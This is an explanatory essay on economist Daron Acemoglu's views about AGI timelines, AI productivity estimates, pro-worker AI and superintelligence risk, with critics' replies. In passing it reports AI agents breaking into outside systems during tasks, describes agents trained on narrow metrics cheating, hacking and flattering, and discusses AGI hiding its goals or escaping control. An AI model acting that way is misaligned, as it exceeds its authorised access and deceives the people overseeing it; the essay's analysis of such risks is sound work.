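# Daron Acemoglu on artificial general intelligence and existential risk from AI

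## What Acemoglu claims, and the terms he uses

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a prominent sceptic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that would match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work. He doubts that AGI is close and objects to it as a goal for the industry. He also thinks talk of all-powerful machines distracts from the harm that AI already does to workers, democracy and public information. Yet in 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026, after AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction) had broken into outside computer systems, he blamed the way companies train their models and saw no sign of an intelligence too great to control.

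Acemoglu came to AI from the study of institutions and labour markets. His research on how institutions shape prosperity earned him the 2024 Nobel prize in economics (Fortune, 2026). Two of his books, both listed in Social Europe's profile *Daron Acemoglu*, show where his interest in technology comes from. *Why Nations Fail*, written with James Robinson, traces the wealth and poverty of countries to their political and economic institutions, and largely to who holds power and who can check it. *Power and Progress*, written with Simon Johnson, examines similar questions of power across a thousand years of new technology.

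His research on automation and wages bears on AI more directly. With the economist Pascual Restrepo, he treats production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can perform. Automation moves a task from people to machines. As he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), this lowers labour's share of income because people do fewer of the tasks, although wages may go up or down. New tasks for people have the opposite effect on labour's share. Acemoglu cites work by David Autor and co-authors that connects 40 to 50 percent of the human work in today's US labour market with such new tasks. His standard example of automation outpacing the creation of new tasks is industrial robots. In an essay for the journal *Nature*, which the site Réseau Bastille carries in French as *Pourquoi nous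 devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale* (2026), he writes that robots raised productivity while many of the communities most exposed to them lost jobs and pay. He uses the same task-by-task reasoning to estimate that AI will add only about 0.55% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years.

Acemoglu does not oppose automation, as he firmly told Cowen. He argues that societies choose the mix of automation and new tasks. When Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers brought in robots, he said, they also redesigned jobs and created many new tasks, which American companies did not do. He had already applied this idea to AI in *Harms of AI* (2021), where he attributed the technology's possible harms to how companies and governments develop and use it, not to its nature. He wants AI development to shift toward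 what he calls pro-worker AI, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable instead of replacing them. For example, a nurse or an electrician might use it to take on harder problems than their training now allows.

### The terms

Acemoglu has defined AGI in different ways. In *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), published in the *Washington Post*, he described it as the moment when machines "reason and perform at human or superhuman levels in most activities", including judgment, creativity and design. In an August 2024 article for Project Syndicate, reprinted in the *Oman Observer* as *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, he described it as "a superintelligence that can outperform all humans in most cognitive tasks". In the *Nature* essay of August 2026, he gave what he called the usual definition, an AI system that can match or surpass human abilities in most of the tasks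 with the greatest economic value.

The 2024 and 2026 definitions of AGI set different bars and count different tasks, so the claim that AGI is not close is unclear unless the speaker specifies a definition. The 2024 definition requires a system to outperform every human, including the best specialist, while the 2026 definition requires it only to match people. Software that did the ordinary work of accountants, lawyers and programmers as well as they do might meet the 2026 definition but not the 2024 one if a few accountants were still better. The reverse is also possible. A system that reasoned better than everyone but could not wire a house or lift a patient would meet the 2024 definition, but whether it met the 2026 one would depend on how much of the economy's most valuable work is physical.

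The 2024 wording also removes the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Acemoglu's 2024 definition of AGI is nearly the same. It is better to reserve "superintelligence" for the Institute's definition and use "AGI" for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or at most economically valuable ones, because a forecaster can consistently think that AGI is near and superintelligence is far off.

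Alignment means that an AI system acts on the goals and values people intend for it, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Acemoglu defines alignment similarly in the 2024 article, asking whether a model's results match the objectives and values of its users and designers. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (September 2026), which Social Europe reprinted a week later as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he accepted that current models plainly do things that conflict with human objectives, and then asked which humans and whose objectives. A model that obeyed its manufacturer perfectly would be aligned in the engineers' sense but could still work against the people whose jobs it took. He calls this wider question societal alignment and keeps it separate from the problem of a superintelligence that pursues its own goals.

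Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. That loss could happen slowly, without a machine uprising. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe AI gradually displacing people from the economy, culture and government until human influence is permanently lost, which they count as an existential catastrophe. A disaster from which people recover, such as ten years of mass unemployment, does not count as existential, however much suffering it causes. Some of Acemoglu's own fears are harder to classify. One of his examples is a company that uses AI to destroy democracy, and such a company might hold power for a decade or for ever.

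Acemoglu's newest term is "distorted intelligence", meaning capable but unreliable behaviour that arises when companies train models on narrow, imperfect measures. He is referring to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a chosen measure, such as the share of tasks completed or users' approval. His use of the term depends on a demanding definition of intelligence. In October 2026 Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on Twitter, which the economist Joshua Gans answered and collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu wrote there that plants and insects pursue goals largely on their own, but nobody considers that intelligence, which is "general-purpose and holistic" and usually well adapted to its environment. He added that current models have impressive capabilities.

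### Timing, priority and direction

Acemoglu's readers, friendly and hostile, often treat his position as one thing. It contains at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Acemoglu's timing claim is that AGI is not close. Events can settle this forecast if everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as AGI. In 2021 he called current technologies "far from general intelligence", and in 2024 he thought it "highly unlikely" that the world was even on the path to AGI. Someone can accept this forecast without accepting the rest of his position. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to the 2021 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a comparison with climate change, where storms and fires today are no reason to ignore a possible famine in 2100. Someone who thinks AGI is as far away as that famine may still want researchers to work on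 its dangers now, and may think it would be good to build eventually.

The priority claim is that attention to superintelligence crowds out nearer dangers. It has two parts that need separate support: that the nearer dangers deserve more attention than they get, and that concern about superintelligence is a reason they don't get it. In a passage that MIT News quotes from another of his Project Syndicate articles, Acemoglu ranked AI among "the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced" but denied that the risk lay mainly in superintelligent machines ruling over people. He feared more for people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. The priority claim does not depend on the forecast. In his 2024 "Corporation X" thought experiment, Acemoglu supposes that AGI will arrive at some date, say 2040, and asks who controls AI one year earlier. His answer is a company or some other group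 of humans, who could already do the damage that people expect from AGI. A reader who expects AGI by 2030, and looks forward to it, could agree with every step and conclude that governments should worry about the company first.

The direction claim is that pursuing AGI is itself harmful, whether or not anyone succeeds, because of how it affects money, talent and design. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu called the AGI ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". He told Cowen that he targets AGI through large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) because it is "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources". In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson list a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" among the reasons companies may invest too little in tools that help workers.

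People who reject Acemoglu's forecast and priorities can still share that objection. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also complains that AI companies are racing towards systems "designed to replace people". But the institute's press release cites experts who expect superintelligence in less than ten years, and its campaign exists to draw more public attention to superintelligence. Much of Aguirre's worry is about what happens if the companies succeed. Acemoglu's objection applies even if they fail, because a company that tries for a decade to build AGI has still used up that time and may have automated many jobs along the way.

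### His public statements, 2021 to 2026

Six statements mark the course of his position. Two of them are collective texts, which he signed.

- July 2021, the *Washington Post*: Acemoglu writes that AI is far from general intelligence and that people should attend to its present costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Timing and priority.
- August 2024, Project Syndicate: he argues that the safety debate has fixed on an improbable AGI when the most immediate danger is human misuse of lesser systems. Timing and priority.
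- October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*: the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Direction.
- July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026): economists and AI researchers call for policies and institutions that make AI complement people. Direction, in a mild form.
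- August 2026, *Nature*: Acemoglu writes that leading companies' obsession with AGI pushes AI towards replacing workers, and proposes pro-worker AI instead. Direction.
- September 2026, Project Syndicate: he attributes the misconduct of AI agents to distorted intelligence and not to superintelligence. Timing and direction.

Some of these labels need qualifying. Acemoglu's signature commits him to a text, but his fellow signatories may have had other reasons for signing. The October 2025 statement, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October, opposes a goal and so belongs under direction. But its two conditions are about safety and consent, and its introductory paragraph lists possible human extinction among the concerns, alongside economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. The signatories make no forecast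 of their own in the statement, so both someone who expects superintelligence next year and someone who thinks it is a century away could sign it.

The economists' statement of July 2026 includes the sentence "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (quoted in Newsday, 2026). This is only a possibility, and radically more powerful AI is not necessarily AGI, but the tone is quite different from that of 2021. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, chose to quote the statement's call to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". His own comment for the press release was also about the need to "redirect AI".

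In the list, Acemoglu's emphasis shifts from timing and priority to direction in 2025, but he had written about direction before then. *How AI Fails Us*, which he co-wrote, urged researchers and funders to turn away from "centralized autonomous general intelligence" and towards tools that extend human cooperation. In *Rethinking AI*, a set of slides in the archive of the Biden White House, he contrasted two visions for the field: machines smarter and more powerful than most humans, and machines that complement human abilities. He traced the second to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and to early computer scientists such as J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart.

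The priority claim has changed more. The September 2026 label omits it because Acemoglu did not repeat it there in its old form. He still warned against confusing the control of rogue machines with the question of whose objectives AI serves, and he still saw no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. But he called preventing a rogue superintelligence "the more urgent challenge" of the two and wrote that both certainly matter.

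## Why Acemoglu thinks AGI is not close

Acemoglu seldom puts a date on AGI. He bases his argument on what jobs consist of, how often software makes mistakes, and how slowly organisations change. His fullest recent account is a July 2026 essay for the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, which appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Some of his reasons concern whether AGI is near, while others concern only how soon it would show up in economic statistics, and he does not always distinguish the two.

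### Jobs, errors and habits

Acemoglu sees a job as a bundle of tasks that is harder to automate than the individual tasks. In O'Donnell's *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims* (2026), a May interview for *MIT Technology Review*, he gives the example of an X-ray technician, who handles 30 different tasks, from taking patients' histories to organising archives of mammograms. A person moves easily between those tasks and the databases and formats they require. Acemoglu asks how many separate tools an AI would need to do the same. He calls selling agents as replacements for whole workers "a losing proposition" and thinks they suit particular parts of someone's work. His argument relies on a current weakness of agents, and it would no longer hold if they learned to move between tasks as people do.

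He also doubts that AI is reliable enough. Acemoglu injured both arms by typing in 1997 and has dictated to a speech-recognition program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, ever since. By his account it was nearly 95% accurate then, and the makers of a recent version advertise 99%. But the remaining errors can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a user still has to proofread every email. He expects the same problem with automation in general. Models write impressive code and read scans well in laboratory settings, where someone has defined the task clearly, but he writes that engineers in companies spend a lot of time debugging that code, and that radiologists struggle to combine the software's judgment with their own.

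Small error rates matter more when a job has many parts. Suppose an agent does each of the technician's 30 tasks correctly 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and nobody catches them. It will complete all 30 without a mistake only about 74% of the time. Better models, or agents that check their own work, would raise that figure, so the argument again depends on how fast the technology improves.

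Acemoglu compares the adoption of AI to that of electricity. He writes that New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. He thinks productive use of AI could spread even more slowly, because firms must divide tasks between staff and models, professionals must learn to work with them, and managers must decide what they want. Someone also has to build good applications. Dragon's owners sold it in 2000 to a company that went bankrupt within months, and later owners turned towards medical and corporate customers. Consumers gained almost nothing over the next two decades, although the underlying technology kept improving. Acemoglu told O'Donnell that AI still has no applications as usable as Word or PowerPoint were.

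This argument is good when applied to productivity but poor when applied to AGI, because a laboratory could build a system that matches people at most valuable tasks and then wait years for hospitals to reorganise around it. Such a system might also speed up its own adoption, since software that could do most office work could presumably write the missing applications. Acemoglu allowed in his Conversations with Tyler interview that agents might help to produce these applications within two or three years, which he said would be "a game-changer", but he expects progress to be slower.

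His remaining reason is that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. People learn from a few examples, form hypotheses, imagine what might happen, try things out and copy others they trust. Models learn from enormous datasets and are very good at finding patterns in them, but Acemoglu thinks they lack anything like live social learning or trial and error. He compares them to the calculator, which far outperforms people at some tasks but has a plainly different kind of intelligence. He concludes that AI should complement people, which is the basis of his case for pro-worker AI.

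That conclusion may be right, but it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The definitions of AGI that Acemoglu uses are about which tasks a system can do, not how it does them, and calculators replaced human clerks without thinking like them. His point about trial and error is more specific, but reinforcement learning gives models a great deal of it before release. They mostly lack a way to keep learning on the job as new employees do.

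### The ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's best-known estimate comes from his 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, as he explains in the abstract (reprinted by The Living Library). When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, a 10% saving on tasks that make up a tenth of the economy raises productivity by about 1%.

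Acemoglu took his inputs from other people's research. According to TerraDaily, a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania found that about 20% of US job tasks might be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. For the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, he used 23%, a figure from a 2024 study of computer vision. He therefore assumes that chatbots and agents will spread about as fast as software that interprets images. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6%, the "5% of the economy" that he usually mentions. For the other three quarters of exposed tasks, implementing AI may cost more than it saves, according to MIT Sloan.

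Early experiments with AI tools suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of exposed tasks, so the overall saving on them is about 14.4%. The complete sum, which Acemoglu's own research centre sets out in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu treats this as an upper limit because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. Adjusting for this lowers his estimate to below 0.53% in the version of the paper that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes. Acemoglu's interviewers often cite a similar figure, 0.55%. He forecasts a larger gain in GDP, 1.1% to 1.6% over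 the decade, because that figure also includes the extra investment that AI brings.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu and get a result ten times as large. The table shows their inputs and how his result changes if he adopts them one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
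| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of value in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

None of these changes produces a boom by itself. Even if AI made the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy free, productivity would rise by only 2.5%. To get a 10% gain at the cost savings he assumes, firms would have to automate nearly 70% of all work in the economy. Acemoglu drew the same conclusion in a June 2026 interview with Fortune, saying that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

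Critics have challenged both the inputs and the formula. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared the estimate with Anthropic's data on how people use its models and found agreement on how much work AI reaches, but not on how much faster it makes people. Laboratory experiments found that AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times faster, while the usage data implied 9 to 12 times. Adhikari attributes the gap between 0.06 and roughly 1 percentage point of growth a year to this difference. However, people tend to use chatbots for tasks the chatbots do well, so the usage data may overstate the typical speed-up. Even a tenfold speed-up, which amounts to a 90% saving on labour, would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain only to about 2.2% if he changed nothing else. Much of the gap in growth probably comes from how many exposed tasks each side expects firms to automate.

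The omissions from both estimates may matter more. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic complains that Acemoglu spends one sentence on excluding the gains from AI that improves existing machines and software. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their own estimate leaves out AI's automation of research. If AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, neither calculation can capture the effect, and savings on today's tasks are a poor guide to growth.

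Acemoglu assumed there would be no AGI when he chose the inputs for the 0.66% estimate, so citing it as evidence against AGI is circular. In the *Humanist Review* essay he explains that the 5% reflects his judgment in 2024 of what models could do and how they would develop by 2030. He expected them to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the economy. More complex office work would take longer because it needs judgment and social skill, and physical work would have to wait for better robots. He also thought the public would not let AI run companies, air traffic control or psychotherapy by itself. If AGI arrived in 2029, the 20% would be far too low and the 0.66% would probably be wrong too. Acemoglu himself mostly reasons from his doubts about AGI to modest gains.

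### What has happened since

The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of his claims about bundled tasks and reliability. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the index measures how often the agents' work is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

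An agent that fails on most projects still can't replace a freelancer. A freelance project is also better defined than the X-ray technician's job, since the client has already decided what to ask for. But these projects involve many steps and require the agent to deliver a finished piece of work, and Acemoglu expected agents to struggle with that. A sixteenfold improvement in 13 months is hard to reconcile with his view that AI would take much longer to handle complex office work than simple office work.

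Others also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders, whose forecasts Acemoglu especially distrusts, came closest, although they were slightly too optimistic.

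According to a machine-made wiki of *The Economist*'s articles up to mid-2026, the magazine has objected that his 5% figure rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable. On 17 August the magazine then published a broader attack on his reputation, headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, defends him against most of it but concedes that the productivity estimate may prove too low.

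The objection is sound about the 20%. That figure comes from judgments of 2023 models, and Acemoglu's allowance for later progress now looks too small. The objection is weaker against the 23%, which concerns what firms would find profitable. If the exposed share doubled to 40% and nothing else changed, the ten-year gain would be 1.3%, still far below the industry's forecasts.

Smith, whom *The Economist* quoted against Acemoglu, also says he was "highly critical" of the AI paper. His August 2026 post is mostly about a new paper in which Acemoglu and three co-authors argue that a shortage of young workers leads firms to adopt labour-saving technology, which raises growth and wages. Smith asks how Acemoglu can rely on automation to make up for falling birth rates while warning that AI will hold down wages and add little to productivity. Cowen had asked Acemoglu a similar question in July, and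 Acemoglu replied that automation can be very valuable where workers are scarce, if a society chooses its technologies well. That is a reasonable answer about automation in general, but it does not help settle how large AI's contribution will be.

His published reply to *The Economist* did not either, at least in the passages that Onoja quotes. In those, he objects to the article's unnamed economists and to its being published alongside a dismissive review of his new book. His most direct answer came a month before the attack, when he told Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected and useful applications more slowly. He said he would now revise the estimate up "a little bit, but not radically".

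Whether a small revision is enough depends on adoption, and the evidence on adoption supports him better. In the July essay he wrote that AI's progress had not yet appeared in the productivity statistics, and that several studies had found no significant gain at most firms that had adopted it. O'Donnell reported in May that studies repeatedly found no effect on overall employment. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that impressive trials may not carry over to the wider economy partly because researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to do so, which many employers don't. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a delay of this sort to Acemoglu's framework and bases its timing on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing.

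These findings cover the AI that firms were using in early 2026 or before, so they cannot show what the agents of November 2026 will do once companies have had time to work with them. Cowen suggested that AI should add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. Half a point would be about seven times Acemoglu's rate. Acemoglu answered that the 1990s boom followed some 20 years of investment, and that he expects one or two very good years by 2034 in an otherwise unremarkable decade.

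### Signing "We Must Act Now"

Two days before that conversation, Acemoglu had signed the economists' statement "We Must Act Now". Its signatories write that more powerful AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (as printed in Forbes, 2026). They mention both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates signed, and the list soon approached 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

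The organisers left room for sceptics by qualifying every claim about speed in the statement with "may" or "could". Still, one of them, Anton Korinek, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, while AI "may give us only a few years". That same month, Acemoglu used the example of electricity to argue that change would be slow.

Acemoglu can consistently expect a slow decade and want governments to prepare for a fast one. He told Cowen that the future is "very uncertain, much more than usual", and AI agents have made it more so. But this uncertainty is hard to reconcile with how he presented his 2024 estimate, as a gain of "no more than" 0.66%. Anyone who thinks a second Industrial Revolution within ten years is likely enough to need urgent preparation should give a much wider range.

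## Why Acemoglu thinks attention to superintelligence is misplaced

Acemoglu puts three nearer dangers ahead of superintelligence: lost work, weakened democracy and damage to public knowledge. In *Harms of AI*, he said that no conclusive evidence showed these dangers to be imminent or large, but he wanted people to understand them early because they might be hard to reverse. That cautious account has held up better than his *Washington Post* article of the same year, in which he wrote of "the tangible costs that AI is imposing right now".

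### Work

Acemoglu fears that AI will take over tasks faster than cheaper output and new tasks create demand for labour elsewhere. He has good evidence that automation can do this, but most of it concerns robots and conventional software. In the *Nature* essay, he cites his research with Restrepo on the US labour market since 1980, which suggests that automation did much to widen inequality by reducing demand for people in routine jobs. His *Atlantic* article *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026) extends the point to 40 years of digital technology.

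Acemoglu expects the pattern to intensify as AI spreads. He is reasoning by analogy from robots to AI, and the two technologies differ. Robots went into factories, often in particular towns, so the losses were concentrated there. Office software reaches workers almost everywhere at once, which could make the effect milder in any one town but much larger in total.

There is less direct evidence on AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, followed the links in the 2021 article and found that the closest support was a paper Acemoglu had co-written. It found that workplaces exposed to AI were cutting other hiring as they took on AI staff, but it reported "no discernible relationship" between AI exposure and jobs or wages across whole occupations and industries. In an August 2026 interview, Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*,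 Acemoglu said there was not much evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and that employment in customer service had barely moved. So mass job loss from AI is itself a forecast, and the slow adoption that makes him doubt a productivity boom should delay those losses too.

Acemoglu objects that pursuing AGI steers money towards the wrong products. He and his colleagues point out that OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that pursues this is trying to build substitutes for workers. Two of the three aircraft maintenance tools they imagine illustrate the alternative. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide anyone with a screwdriver through a repair, and its makers hope that robots will eventually do the rest. The other reads a trained mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data, suggests which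 tests to run, and generates practice cases. Either tool could help an airline keep its planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

According to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu and his fellow panellists said companies build so few tools of the second kind because vendors rely on automation and data capture for profit, general-purpose models fit specialised work badly, and AGI appeals to developers. In *Nature*, he also blames the tax code, which he writes gives American firms that automate a cost advantage of 20 to 25% where a machine and a worker would otherwise cost about the same.

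These reasons imply different remedies. If profits and taxes drive the choice, companies would keep automating even if every executive lost interest in AGI. The tax advantage is easier to measure than the influence of an ideal, which is hard to separate from the wish to make money. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also vary in how certain they sound. They write in the Hamilton Project version of their paper that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

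Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI in advance. Under the paper's definition, a tool must expand workers' abilities and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets more people do an expert's job helps the newcomers but may lower the expert's pay. Gans notes that education does the same, and nobody objects to it on workers' behalf. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that such "expertise-levelling" has mixed effects. They call only one of their five types of technology unambiguously pro-worker, the type that creates new tasks. Gans replies that people can seldom tell beforehand which tools will do that. He wants economists to start by identifying the market failure, as they did with pollution.

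The tax proposal partly meets his demand, because a tax code that favours machines is an identifiable bias that a government could remove without deciding which AI products are good for workers. His objection applies more strongly to grants for pro-worker tools, because an official would have to choose the tools.

### Democracy and information

Acemoglu fears for democracy partly because of income. He told Lichtenberg that shared prosperity once supported liberal democracy, and that this bargain broke down in the "postindustrial economy", well before today's AI. He did not think liberal democracy could survive if "50, 60, 70% of the people" became jobless and felt dispensable. That is plausible, but unemployment on that scale would presumably require something close to AGI, which he also thinks is necessary for huge productivity gains. His worst case for democracy therefore depends largely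 on a future he considers distant.

His other fear, about control, could come true with less capable machines. In the August 2024 article, reprinted by the Oman Observer, he argues that a company could cause political harm without intending to, by enriching its shareholders until inequality exceeded what a democracy can bear. He cites social media as a precedent for companies causing unintended damage. The precedent supports the claim that such side effects are possible, but not any estimate of how large AI's side effects will be.

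One danger to information is manipulation. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu describes how a platform with data on millions of people can learn about those who never shared their own, and use what it learns to steer their choices. The other danger is that people may stop producing the knowledge everyone relies on. In *Nature*, he argues that vague rules on data ownership let large technology companies take most of the data's value, which weakens the incentive to create and share good data. For example, an electrician who carefully records how she traces difficult faults gains little if a company trains a model on her records and sells it to her competitors.

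This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it has less evidence behind it than his other two concerns. Alexander also objects that the same charge could be made against almost any general-purpose technology, since the printing press, radio and television spread propaganda and warped public debate too. His comparison shows that the charge isn't specific to AI, but it doesn't show that the harm will be small, since printing contributed to a century of religious wars.

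### The Corporation X argument

Listing present harms does not show that they matter more than future ones. Acemoglu's main attempt to show that they do is a thought experiment from August 2024, which accepts for the sake of argument his opponents' premise that AGI will arrive. Its steps and two conclusions are as follows.

1. AGI arrives at some date T. If AI starts to act for itself earlier, that day is T.
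2. Until T, people control AI.
3. A year before T, AI is already extremely capable.
4. Whoever controls it then, "Corporation X", can use it for any purpose, and its aims differ from the public's.
5. Therefore the harms that people fear from AGI could come before AGI.
6. Therefore aligning AGI would not make people safe.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on a clear boundary between AI that people direct and AI that acts on its own, but autonomy has grown by degrees. An agent may work for hours on a goal that a person set, using means that nobody chose, and in 2026 some agents broke into outside systems while doing so. If that counts as acting on its own, T has passed and people's control is already incomplete. If T requires full independence, then in the year before T people will share control with systems that often act on their own. Corporation X would then be a danger to the public and also have trouble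 managing its own machines, a combination that Acemoglu's setup rules out by definition.

Step 3 is likely if progress is gradual, as Acemoglu expects. It is less certain if AI soon speeds up AI research, because the best system from a year earlier might then be much weaker than the newest one. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index show how much can change in about a year.

Few people would dispute step 4's claim that a company's aims differ from the public's, but its claim that Corporation X could do whatever it wanted is doubtful. States have courts and armies, and companies have employees who can refuse orders or leak information. Acemoglu considers rival firms, but replies that competition could make them more ruthless. Even if it did, strong rivals would make it harder for a ruthless firm to enslave a country. His remedy, much stronger institutions to rein in technology companies,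 assumes that outsiders can restrain Corporation X if they act in time.

With those qualifications, step 5 follows, and it is important. A group of people with very powerful AI could do terrible things even if the AI stayed under their control. However, a danger that arrives sooner isn't necessarily worse. Many dictatorships have ended because people die, quarrel and depend on subordinates. A superintelligence that escaped control might have none of these weaknesses, and extinction would be permanent. But a regime that used AI to replace its subordinates could also last a very long time, so the comparison doesn't consistently support or undermine Acemoglu's view.

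Step 6 is true as he states it, but "alignment is not enough" does not mean that alignment is unnecessary. Acemoglu points out that no safety research would have prevented a driver from using his car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. He is right, but cars still need brakes. He could make a stronger argument. If alignment means that AI reliably does what its owner wants, then solving alignment would give Corporation X a more effective tool. That would be a reason to work on alignment and institutions together.

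The two dangers may also make each other worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks more likely or harder to handle. For example, a company like Corporation X that had escaped democratic control could ignore requests to stop building an unsafe system.

### Alexander's objection

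Alexander made his objection three years before the Corporation X article. He complained that the *Washington Post* piece went straight from the harms of existing AI to advising readers to stop worrying about superintelligence, without arguing that superintelligence would be safe. He also thinks superintelligence poses a different kind of danger. People have always misused technology, but a superintelligence would be "an entirely new class of actor", whose ethics its makers would only partly control.

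Acemoglu answers part of this in his 2024 argument. He gives a reason to worry about people first that holds even if AGI is coming, which the 2021 article lacked. He also denies that the feared outcome requires a new class of actor, since people could use obedient machines to enslave others. But he says little there about how dangerous the new actor would be once it arrived. For that, he relies on his view that the world is probably not on the path to AGI, so a reader who rejects this forecast has little reason to stop worrying about superintelligence.

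Such a reader could worry about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't, in response to a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alexander adds that the research overlaps, because methods that reveal how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether an AGI was hiding its goals. To argue that people should worry less about superintelligence, Acemoglu needs to show that worrying about it has a downside.

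### Does talk of AGI serve the industry?

Acemoglu suggests that one harm of attention to superintelligence is hype. In the 2024 article he writes that the more people discuss how a superintelligent AI might act, the more the public will think that AGI is imminent. Investors then invest heavily, he says, talent follows, and technology executives "get another free pass".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this and found none. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute, though the explanation is a good one. Still, finding no evidence of a causal link does not rule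 one out.

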